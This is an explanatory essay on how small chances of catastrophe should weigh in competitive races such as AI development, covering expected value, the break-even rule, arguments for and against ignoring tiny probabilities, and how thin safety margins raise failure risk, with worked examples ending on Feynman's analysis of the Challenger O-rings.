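# When small chances of catastrophic error should count in decisions about dangerous races

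## What does it mean to weigh a small chance of catastrophe?

A dangerous race is a competition in which being ahead is an advantage and competitors sacrifice safety for speed. Each step forward, such as a weapons test, a rocket launch or the training of a more capable AI system, benefits whoever takes it. But it also carries a small chance, perhaps one in a thousand or one in a million, of a mistake that ruins the whole enterprise, often for the rivals as well. Most steps go well, and nobody who takes one expects disaster. Philosophers and risk analysts have argued for decades over whether a careful person may therefore ignore such a small chance.

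In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately advancing AI no faster than safety work allows. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on the tools needed for such pacing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from Amodei's call and models a race between two firms mathematically. The model is simple enough to describe in a paragraph, and it contains most of the parts of any dangerous race.

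At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from not at all to full speed. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so each has a reason to hurry. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or public preparedness, rises at a steady rate, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. No disaster can occur while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may occur at any time, and moving further above never lowers the risk and may raise it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if one of them held back.

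A catastrophe is a loss so large and irreversible that it ends the course of action and no later gain can make up for it. The stake is everything the catastrophe would destroy, including the future gains it would prevent. The safety threshold is the point beyond which an action or a capability can cause the catastrophe, and the safety margin is the distance between that point and where one operates. Engineers often express this margin as a ratio called the safety factor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), builders commonly make bridges strong enough for two or three times the heaviest load they predict.

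Technical writers use "risk" in several senses. Sometimes it means the probability of an unwanted event. In many fields it means that probability multiplied by the severity of the event, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to an American study of reactor safety from 1975. The per-step risk, written p below, is a risk in the first sense, the probability that one test, launch or training run causes the catastrophe. People who call a risk small often mean that p is small, which leaves open how severe the catastrophe would be.

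### Expected value

Decision theorists combine the two numbers by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The sum is the action's expected value, and the standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected value.

To decide whether to risk the worst outcome, one has to know how much worse it is than the others, as well as how likely it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60 percent. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes and the chance of rain stay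 the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected value of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The walker should now leave it, because getting wet is less bad compared with the alternatives.

The values here measure how much an outcome matters, which need not be proportional to money. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made the point in 1738 with a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. On average the ticket pays 10,000, so a rich man does well to buy it. A pauper who put his last 9,000 ducats into it would be foolish, since losing them would hurt him far more than the prize would help. (Many writers say "expected utility" to mark the difference. "Expected value" will do, provided the units are units of what matters.)

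An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. The usual argument for deciding by it is that this works best in the long run, since over many independent repetitions of the same bet, the average gain per bet almost certainly comes close to the expected value. But many important choices do not repeat, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, and their outcomes are often not independent of one another. The argument is even weaker in a dangerous race, because a catastrophe ends the series, so a competitor cannot make up the loss in later rounds the way a casino makes up for a losing night.

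Another defence of maximising expected utility does not depend on repeating the gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey certain axioms chooses as though maximising expected utility, even in a single choice. One axiom is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires all of the axioms, but this defence still suits a one-off decision about ruin better than one that relies on repetition.

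### The break-even rule

Suppose a step gains b when it goes well and loses L, the stake, when it goes wrong. It goes wrong with probability p and well with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

(1 − p) × b − p × L.

Not taking the step counts as zero. The step is worth taking when the expression is above zero, which means that b must be greater than p × b + p × L, or p × (b + L). Dividing both sides by b + L gives the break-even rule:

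take the step only if p < b / (b + L).

The highest tolerable chance of error depends only on the ratio of the stake L to the gain b, so both can be measured in any common unit. If the stake is 99 times the gain, the limit is 1 in 100. When the stake is much larger than the gain, the limit is close to b/L, so doubling the stake roughly halves it.

Medicine has had a version of this rule since 1980, when Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* showed how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the result. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). Equivalently, the chance that treatment is a mistake must be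 below B/(B + H), which is the break-even rule.

If a drug helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a healthy one, the doctor should give it whenever the probability of disease is above 10 percent. This policy would be right even if most of the prescriptions turned out to be unnecessary. The rule therefore permits a large chance of error when errors do little harm, but only a tiny chance in a dangerous race, where L may be thousands of times b.

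Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those on which doctors act. One explanation they offer is double counting. The rule requires the probabilities and the values to be independent of each other, but some applications used the same facts for both. Someone deciding about a race would make a similar mistake by reducing the stake because the catastrophe seems unlikely, and then also multiplying it by a small p.

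### A step that gains 1 and risks 20,000

Suppose a step gains 1 unit if it goes well and loses 20,000 units if it causes a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe, p, is 1 in 10,000. The step's expected value is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 20,000, or about −1, so it loses on average. A decision-maker who rounds p to zero would count the same step as a sure gain of 1.

Rounding p to zero changes the first term negligibly, from 0.9999 to 1, but it changes the second term from 2 to 0. Rounding is harmless in ordinary arithmetic because the dropped number stays small. Here it does not, because the second term multiplies it by 20,000.

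If the catastrophe instead means a loss of 5,000 and everything else stays the same, the expected loss falls to 0.5. The step is then worth 0.9999 − 0.5, or about +0.5, so the decision-maker should take it.

| Stake | Value with p rounded to zero | Exact value at p = 1 in 10,000 | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | +1 | −1.0001 | 1 in 20,001 |
| 5,000 | +1 | +0.4999 | 1 in 5,001 |

So p alone does not determine whether the step is worth taking. One in 10,000 is twice the tolerable risk in the upper row and half of it in the lower, and someone who rounds this risk to zero cannot tell the rows apart. Rounding happens to lead to the right choice in the lower row, but it still makes the step look twice as good as it is.

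The two rows could also describe how two parties see the same step. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own future profits, and they remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account. Suppose a firm stands to lose 5,000 and the public, including the firm, stands to lose 20,000, for the same gain of 1. The firm should go ahead if it counts only its own losses, but the public should want it stopped. Both can reach these conclusions from the same probability without making an arithmetic mistake.

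One of the example's two questionable assumptions is that standing still carries no risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses above the safety threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up, because its existing capabilities keep producing risk. If holding back carried the same 1-in-10,000 chance of the same catastrophe as taking the step, the decision-maker would face the expected loss of 2 units either way, and the step would be worth taking for its gain. The rule should therefore count only the danger that the step adds.

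The other assumption is that only expected value matters. Critics object that this rules out a common kind of caution, taking special care to avoid large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. If every death counts equally and the deaths add up, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so the theory requires us to prefer risking the fifty. Some people find that wrong. Part of the disagreement can be resolved by adjusting L, the stake, since the loss of a whole community, or of everything that would have followed, may be worse than the sum of the individual deaths. L should then be larger, and the same rule will favor more caution. Someone who agrees about L and still wants extra caution rejects the assumption that only expected value matters.

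### What the answer turns on

Anyone who applies the rule to a real race must also determine whether a probability can be too small to count, whether the stated probability is right, how many steps there are, and what the rivals do.

Some who would ignore such risks claim that a decision-maker may treat a probability below some level as zero. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a cook who is missing an ingredient and decides whether to drive to the local shops without seriously considering that he might kill someone on the way. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, holds that people should discount very small probabilities to zero however much is at stake. Those who would count such risks claim that large stakes can make up for a small chance. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, allowed that someone who worries about a one-in-a-million chance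 of killing one person may be irrational, and asked whether the same is true of a nuclear engineer who considers an equal chance of killing a million. In the running example, a cut-off at 1 in 1,000 would reduce the expected loss of 2 units to zero, while one at 1 in 100,000 would not change it.

The estimate of p may itself be wrong. Engineers can count the failures of a component that has been in service for years, but for a new type of component they have to rely on expert judgement, and the first attempt at anything in a race is more like the new component. With a stake of 5,000, the step looked comfortably worth taking when p was 1 in 10,000, but it is not worth taking if the true p is a little over 1 in 5,000. An estimate of the chance of something that has never happened could easily be off by a factor of two.

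Small chances also add up over repeated steps, and a race seldom consists of just one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines reactors with many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. Designers who ignored every chance that small would fairly soon have a catastrophe.

Finally, the effect of refusing a bad step can depend on what rivals do. A competitor's refusal protects everyone if the others refuse too. But if a rival takes the step, the competitor who refused still faces the danger and has given up the gain.

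## Can a probability be so small that it should count as zero?

Probability discounting is the rule of treating any probability below some cut-off as zero before calculating the expected value. If the rule is right and the cut-off is high enough, the step that gains 1 and risks 20,000 may be worth taking after all.

### A game worth an infinite sum

The rule began with a gambling puzzle. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel Bernoulli, sent a colleague in Paris a puzzle about dice, which the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer later restated with a coin. A player tosses the coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 1 coin, on the second 2, on the third 4, and the prize keeps doubling. The chances of winning these prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible prize adds 1/2 coin to the expected winnings, and the total is infinite. A player who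 went by expected value would pay any price for a single game, but Bernoulli and Cramer agreed that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins. Philosophers now call this the St Petersburg game.

Nearly all of the infinite sum comes from runs of tails so long that nobody will ever see one. Bernoulli concluded in 1714, in a letter printed in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), that "cases which have a very small probability must be neglected and counted for nulls". In 1728 he tried to apply this rule to the game. He reasoned that a person who refuses to pay 20 coins to play must regard winning more than 20 as impossible, and the chance of that is 1 in 32. If chances of that size or smaller count as zero, the game is worth 2 coins.

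Bernoulli also saw a problem with his own proposal. He thought it impossible to say where the limit lies, since there is no more reason to treat a chance of 1 in 100 as zero than a chance of 1 in 99. Cramer preferred to limit the value of the money, and assumed that winnings beyond about 17 million coins would give him no further pleasure. This brings the value of the game down to 13 coins. He told Bernoulli that he could find his own limit by asking himself how much wealth he would enjoy, but could never find the point at which a probability becomes zero.

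### Where to put the cut-off

The French naturalist Buffon based his threshold for ignoring a probability on what people fear. His 1777 essay is available in English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010). Buffon's mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. Buffon reasoned that people fear death more than anything else, yet such a man does not worry about dying before tomorrow, so a chance this small should not affect anybody. He rounded it to 1 in 10,000. Daniel Bernoulli objected in a letter that the men without this fear are those who are not already ill, so he suggested 1 in 100,000 instead.

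The mathematician Condorcet set the cut-off at 1 in 144,768. According to Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), this was the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which Condorcet thought nobody would worry about. Monton, who defended treating tiny probabilities as zero in a 2019 paper, suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion (a 2 followed by 15 zeros) but allows people to choose their own cut-off within reason.

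Dropping every prize whose chance is below the cut-off gives these prices for the St Petersburg game:

| Cut-off | Price of the game | A one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 6.5 coins | counts as zero |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 8.5 coins | counts as zero |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 25 coins | counts in full |

All three prices are finite and not absurd, so the game gives little reason to prefer one cut-off to another. But Monton's cut-off is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, and that difference matters a great deal to anyone in charge of something dangerous. An engineer who accepted Monton's rule would still have to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown.

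Buffon's argument for the high cut-off is weak. A man of 56 may ignore the chance of dying today because there is little he can do about it. Buffon himself considered the objection that someone who takes charge of a friend's money will write a note about it the same day, which looks like a precaution against sudden death. He replied that the man acts out of honesty, not fear. That may well be his motive, but the friend only needs the note if the man might die. So a careful person does act on a chance of about 1 in 10,000 when someone else would bear the loss, as the public would in many dangerous races.

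### Pascal's mugging

The modern case for the rule comes largely from an example called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a passer-by for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to give her a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If she puts the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in a quadrillion, paying gains her 1,000 happy days in expectation, far more than the money could otherwise buy. If she trusts him less, he can promise more days. Kosonen explains that a person who maximises expected utility has to pay once the promise is large enough, unless there is a limit to how much an outcome can matter to her.

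Most people find it absurd to pay the stranger. Monton objects that people who reason this way will needlessly end up poor. The long-run defence of expected value does not help them, because someone who paid every such stranger for a whole lifetime would almost certainly never receive a happy day in return.

Threats work the same way as promises. Someone could claim that the next test in a weapons programme has a 1-in-10^20 chance (10^20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros) of destroying 10^30 future lives. The expected loss would be 10^10 lives, more than the world's present population, so the programme should apparently stop because of a number somebody made up. People in a race therefore have a good reason to want a limit on which chances they must consider. They also have a self-interested reason, since a high cut-off would excuse them from considering real dangers.

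### Small risks in ordinary life

A more modest argument for ignoring small chances is that people have limited attention, and a cut-off gives them a point at which to stop considering risks. Nobody can consider every way a trip to the shops might end in disaster, and anyone who tried would get nothing else done.

This argument seems right for the cook, but it holds only when thinking about a risk takes a lot of effort compared with what the thinking might save. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a month of a committee's time is small by comparison. And once somebody has estimated the chance of catastrophe, leaving it out of the calculation saves almost no effort.

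Regulators and philosophers call a risk *de minimis* when it is small enough to ignore. Martin Smith, who gave the example of the cook, thinks that probability is the wrong measure of whether a risk is small. He counts a risk as small when the event would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation if it happened. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is very improbable but needs no special explanation, since some ticket had to win. This account may excuse the cook, but it would be much less helpful to a rocket company that knows one valve in 100,000 sticks, because the company should expect a stuck valve now and then.

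### Parfit's reply

Parfit thought that ignoring small chances is usually harmless because few people are at risk, and that people who ignore them misunderstand this. In his example of a nuclear engineer with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, the expected number of deaths is one.

Parfit's main example was voting. He used an estimate that a single vote has a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, at a time when there were 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is therefore twice the average benefit to each American if that candidate wins. Voting is worthwhile if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting. The large number of people roughly cancels out the small chance, so rounding the chance to zero would ignore a benefit that could justify voting.

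Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, gives a version with a 0.002 percent chance of a million deaths. That is 20 deaths in expectation, and Chappell thinks ignoring the risk would be morally like ignoring 20 certain deaths. Buffon would have to ignore it, since 0.002 percent is 1 in 50,000, which is below his threshold.

A defender of discounting can object that this comparison assumes expected value is the right standard, which is the point in dispute. Twenty certain deaths differ from a gamble in which probably nobody dies. But Parfit's engineer is a problem for the discounter even without the comparison. If the chance counts as zero, the engineer has no reason to spend a single dollar on removing it, even if a billion people live near the reactor, and hardly anyone believes that.

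### One risk or twenty

Someone who still wants a cut-off has to decide what to apply it to. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 10,000 and a launch has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, so the risk counts. An engineer then writes a more careful report that divides the danger into 20 separate causes, such as a cracked seal, a software fault or a lightning strike. Each has a chance of 1 in 20,000, and for simplicity no two can happen together. Every cause is now below the cut-off, so none of them counts. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20,000 units, the report reduces the calculated expected loss from 20 units to zero without any change to the rocket.

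Philosophers call this the partition problem, or the individuation problem. Almost any risk, described in enough detail, can be split into possibilities that are each improbable enough to ignore. A risk can be divided by victim as well as by cause. Kosonen imagines someone shooting into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will very probably hit somebody. If each person may ignore a negligible risk, the shot seems good for everyone in the crowd, since they all enjoy a moment of excitement. In another of Kosonen's cases, many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid. If every operator treats that chance as zero, nobody tries, although together they would almost certainly have succeeded.

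Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with excluding improbable states of the world. A decision-maker who excludes a state no longer cares whether its probability falls or whether its outcome gets worse. So the rocket company would see no benefit in reducing a 1-in-20,000 risk of an explosion to 1 in 20 million, or in moving the launch site away from a city. The exclusion also distorts decisions other than whether to launch, because a company that treats the chance of an explosion as zero has no reason to keep a fire engine ready.

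One fix is to add up the chances of all equally bad outcomes before applying the cut-off, so that the 20 causes count as one risk of 1 in 1,000. But real accidents are seldom equally bad, and if one explosion would destroy slightly more than another, the two count as separate outcomes again.

Tail discounting works better. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe it as a more defensible version of the idea, though they do not accept it. The rule ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best, then sets aside the worst outcomes with a combined probability below the cut-off, and does the same with the best. The outcomes set aside count only for breaking ties. Relabelling the causes no longer makes any difference. If the 20 accidents differ in severity, they still lie next to each other at the bad end of the ranking, and the rule sets aside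 only the worst one or two.

Anyone who uses a cut-off should probably use it in this form. But a catastrophe with a total probability of 1 in 20,000 could still only break ties between otherwise equal options, even if it were ten times worse. It is also odd for a rule about dangerous decisions to set aside the worst outcomes in particular.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas give a more general argument that applies to any theory of how to value gambles. A dying man receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years at 0.999 times that probability. After 50,000 such trades, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and he dies that night.

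The argument has two premises. The first is that each trade is an improvement, because multiplying the reward by ten is worth a tiny loss of probability. The second is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they imply that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that some finite reward is large enough to make even the tiniest chance of it better than a sure good. On a timid theory, the first premise is false because at some point no increase in the reward could make up for a slight loss of probability. Anyone who wants to avoid both kinds of theory has to reject the second premise.

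A discounter is timid. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, he accepts the first 9,205 trades and refuses the next one, which takes the probability just below the cut-off. That ticket would give him ten times as many years with practically the same probability, but he treats it as worthless and would trade it for something as small as a cup of coffee.

The same problem arises with harms, and Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments against timidity are especially strong there. Suppose one programme has a 1.01-in-10,000 chance of killing one person and another has a 0.99-in-10,000 chance of killing a million. If the cut-off lies between those two probabilities, a discounter should choose the second programme.

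Beckstead and Thomas give an example to answer the objection that a slight loss of probability matters a lot when the reward is already huge. A mechanism has a 10 percent chance of being activated, and if activated it saves 1,000 lives. An improved design would save 10,000, except that in 1 percent of activations it would save only 999. The next design would save 100,000, or 998 in the bad case. After a thousand improvements, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and nobody in the bad case. Each improvement multiplies the likely benefit by ten and saves one fewer life in the unlikely bad case, so it is very hard to see which one we should refuse. But on any theory where the original is no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives, we must refuse at least one.

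Timid theories also make decisions depend on unrelated facts. Suppose a test has a 1-in-20,000 chance of ending civilisation, and a discounter ignores it because it falls below a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. Astronomers then announce that an asteroid has a 1-in-15,000 chance of doing the same. The combined chance is now above the cut-off, so part of it counts, and the test may become unacceptable even though the asteroid did not make it any more dangerous. Beckstead and Thomas make this point with an example about lives in distant galaxies. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends "fanaticism", his term for nearly the same thing as recklessness, largely because rejecting it leads to such serious problems.

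None of this proves that one should be reckless. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories conflict with other very plausible principles and rank even the tiniest chance of an infinite reward above any finite reward. They find both recklessness and its alternative implausible. But the difficulty arises only if rewards or losses can grow without limit. The stakes in most races, though very large, are nowhere near 10^50,000 of anything.

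### Paying to end up where one started

A discounter's preferences may also be inconsistent. Cibinel (2023) starts from lotteries in which every outcome has a small probability but none should be ignored, such as a raffle with a million different prizes. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure for deciding which small chances to ignore, including tail discounting, will lead either to verdicts as fanatical as the ones the discounter wanted to avoid or to circular preferences. Letting the cut-off vary with the context does not help.

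Fanatical verdicts could survive a cut-off. Kosonen points out that if the cut-off is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, a chance of 1 in 2 quadrillion still counts in full, and a large enough prize at those odds is better than any certain good. The mugger would only need to make the promise slightly more credible to get its probability above the cut-off.

Ignoring small probabilities can also easily produce circular preferences. Suppose a firm compares its options in pairs and ignores any difference in risk below 10 in 100,000. A catastrophe would lose it 20,000. Pausing gains nothing and carries no risk, going slowly gains 1 with a risk of 6 in 100,000, and going fast gains 2 with a risk of 12 in 100,000. The firm prefers going slowly to pausing, and going fast to going slowly, because each step adds a risk below the cut-off. But it prefers pausing to going fast, because that difference in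 risk is above the cut-off and the expected loss of 2.4 exceeds the gain of 2. If the firm pays 0.1 for each change of plan, it can go from pausing to slow to fast and back to pausing, and end up 0.3 poorer.

Economists and philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. Some versions of discounting avoid circles, but Kosonen thinks another money pump is a serious challenge to all of them. It exploits a violation of the independence axiom, which is part of the basis for expected utility theory. Independence requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, if everything else about the two gambles is the same.

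A firm that counts any risk below 1 in 10,000 as zero can lose money by changing its plans. Suppose a step gains 1 but carries a 1-in-5,000 risk of losing 20,000. The risk is above the cut-off and the step is worth about −3, so the firm plans to stay out. It then learns that a regulator will draw lots and permit only one applicant in four to proceed. Before the draw, a plan to go ahead if permitted carries a risk of only 1 in 20,000. The firm counts this as zero, values the plan at 0.25 and pays 0.1 to adopt it. If it wins permission, the risk is 1 in 5,000 again, so it pays another 0.1 to get out. The firm therefore loses 0.2 if it wins permission and 0.1 if it does not, whereas it would have lost nothing by keeping to its original plan.

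Even if real firms seldom meet anyone trying to exploit them like this, the firm would judge the same step differently before and after the draw, which is a bad property in a safety rule. The firm could be resolute and stick to its original plan, an escape that Kosonen considers, but then it would have to take a step that is now bad by its own rule.

### When the evidence cannot tell a number from zero

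Another, more modest reason for rounding down is that if nobody can tell which tiny probability is right, zero may seem as good as any. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, remarked that there are usually no good theoretical grounds for putting a very small probability at 10^−5 rather than 10^−10. He thought it unreasonable to treat it as an unforgivable sin when someone calls an extremely improbable event impossible.

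The trouble is that the two numbers can lead to different decisions. With a stake of 20 million and a gain of 1, a probability of 10^−5 means an expected loss of 200, while 10^−10 means a loss of 0.002. Someone who thinks the two equally plausible should use their average, which is about 5 × 10^−6 and gives an expected loss of 100. The larger number dominates the average. So being unsure about a small probability is a reason to work with something near the top of the plausible range, unless the top is very implausible, and rounding to zero goes in the opposite direction. (How wrong such estimates tend to be is a separate matter.)

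Rounding down makes more sense when the evidence does not indicate which action is more dangerous. The passer-by has no good reason to think paying the mugger will bring her happy days. For all she knows, some other magician rewards people who refuse. It seems reasonable to treat such possibilities as cancelling out, even if nobody can prove they cancel exactly. A reactor is different because engineers know several ways a core can melt, and running the reactor makes a meltdown more likely than leaving it switched off.

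### One in a million and one in 10^20

Much of the confusion about small chances comes from calling very different numbers "small". A one-in-a-million chance is about that of getting 20 heads in a row, while a chance of 1 in 10^20 is smaller than that of getting 66 in a row. As the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis has pointed out, people in aviation and civil engineering manage chances of 1 in 10,000 or one in a million every day, and they are not falling for Pascal's mugging when they do.

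Seatbelts are a popular example of taking small chances seriously. *Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the example. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and a driver who puts on a seatbelt may be following a general policy against that larger risk. The essay concludes that seatbelts do not show that one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff justify any sacrifice. This is fair, and whether to judge steps singly or as part of a policy matters a lot in a race. But the objection gives no reason to treat the chance as zero. Wearing a seatbelt is worthwhile partly because it takes so little effort, and someone who counts small chances properly will also count the burden of avoiding them.

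The break-even rule already excludes most of the tiny chances that people want a cut-off to exclude. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 8,000 deaths in expectation, which nobody should ignore. A 1-in-10^20 chance of the same disaster means less than a billionth of a death, which can be ignored without any special rule. At those odds, the expected loss reaches one death only if 10^20 lives are at stake, so a cut-off makes little difference until somebody claims a stake that large. Philosophers have not settled what to do in that case, because every option has implausible consequences. But a decision-maker can reasonably ignore the chance if the only support for it is that nobody can rule it out.

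Few of the important risks in a race are like that. A missile crew can mistake a false alarm for an attack, a booster can explode and a reactor can lose its coolant. A per-step risk of such a failure of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million should be counted, and so should a much smaller one if the stake is large enough. The step may still be worth taking. With a gain of 1 and a stake of 20,000, a 1-in-a-million risk is an expected loss of only 0.02, so the competitor should go ahead.

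## What does a thin safety margin do to the chance of error?

We have so far treated the per-step risk, p, as given, but in practice it depends largely on how close to the safety threshold a competitor works and how precisely anyone knows where that threshold lies. The structural engineer A. N. Beal compared reducing safety factors to creeping towards a cliff whose edge is hidden by undergrowth. The first steps are safe and the later ones are not, but nobody can see where the danger begins.

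### Margin divided by uncertainty

Suppose a rocket company fires an engine at an average pressure of 80 bar, and its casings burst at an average of 100 bar, which leaves a safety margin of 20 bar. The pressure varies between firings with a standard deviation of 3 bar, and the strength varies between casings with a standard deviation of 4 bar. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.) If the two variations are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5 bar, so the margin is 20/5, or 4 standard deviations.

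Structural engineers call this ratio the reliability index or safety index. Simiu and Smith (1984), in *Structural Reliability Fundamentals and Their Application to Offshore Structures*, credit this form of it to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell. If both quantities are normally distributed, the index, β, alone determines the chance of failure. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a handout for engineering students, gives that chance as Φ(−β), the share of a bell curve more than β standard deviations below its average.

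If the company wants more thrust and raises the pressure, the chance of a burst changes like this:

| Average pressure | Margin in standard deviations | Chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bar | 4 | 0.003% |
| 82.5 bar | 3.5 | 0.02% |
| 85 bar | 3 | 0.13% |
| 90 bar | 2 | 2.3% |
| 92.5 bar | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 95 bar | 1 | 16% |

Raising the pressure from 80 to 82.5 bar adds about 0.02 percentage points to the risk of a burst. Raising it from 90 to 92.5 bar adds about 4.4 percentage points, over 200 times as much. If a burst would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the first increase raises the expected loss by 0.2 units and the second by 44. A company that gains 1 unit from either increase should therefore make the first but not the second.

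The cut at 90 bar is much worse than the cut at 80 bar, even though it multiplies the risk by only three rather than seven, because the expected loss depends on how much probability the cut adds. The added risk is also easy to miss, because about 98 firings in 100 still succeed at 90 bar.

The index also falls when the uncertainty grows. Suppose the company skips some tests and so knows less about its casings, which doubles the combined uncertainty to 10 bar. The 20 bar margin is now only 2 standard deviations, and the chance of a burst rises about 700-fold, from 0.003 percent to 2.3 percent. A hurried competitor may well both work closer to the threshold and test less. But a company can also make a step safer by learning more about the threshold, without giving up any performance.

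A casing bursts when it passes its threshold. In other cases, such as the race model of Fudenberg and Koh, passing the threshold only makes a catastrophe possible, so the chance of passing it is an upper limit on the per-step risk. Broccardo and Royset add that two systems with the same probability of failure can differ greatly in how severe their failures are.

### When large errors are more common

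Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in one with heavy tails, such as the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A normal error exceeds a margin of 4 standard deviations 0.003 percent of the time. An error with this t distribution exceeds a margin of 4 scale units (the distribution's own unit of spread) about 1.4 percent of the time.

That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because 4 scale units are only 2.3 standard deviations. Measuring both margins in standard deviations is fairer:

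| Margin in standard deviations | Failure rate, normal | Failure rate, Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

At 2 standard deviations the two distributions nearly agree, but at 4 they differ by a factor of about 100. Few measurements fall far enough out to distinguish them. Under either distribution, we should expect fewer than one measurement in 100 to lie more than 3 standard deviations out on the dangerous side. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) describes the same difficulty in testing materials. Engineers often have too little data to choose between two standard curves for a material's strength. The choice hardly matters near the average but can matter enormously in the tails.

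The effect also occurs with less exotic distributions. Simiu and Smith calculated failure probabilities for structural members under wind load, using more realistic distributions for wind speed and steel strength. Members with the same safety index had failure probabilities that differed by up to a factor of ten.

With a gain of 1 and a stake of 20,000, the break-even rule allows a risk of about 1 in 20,000. Keeping the risk that low takes a margin of 3.9 standard deviations if errors are normal and about 16 if they follow the Student t distribution. Extra margin also reduces risk less when the tails are heavy, since doubling it from 4 to 8 standard deviations only divides the risk by about eight. A margin of 16 standard deviations is rarely practical, so a competitor facing heavy tails may do better to find and remove the cause of the large errors.

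### A safety factor of three

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was a failed O-ring, one of the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman examined how NASA had judged the seals to be safe.

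Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, once to a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman disagreed, comparing the ring to a beam in a bridge. If the beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Its design has failed because the beam was not supposed to crack, just as the O-rings were not supposed to erode.

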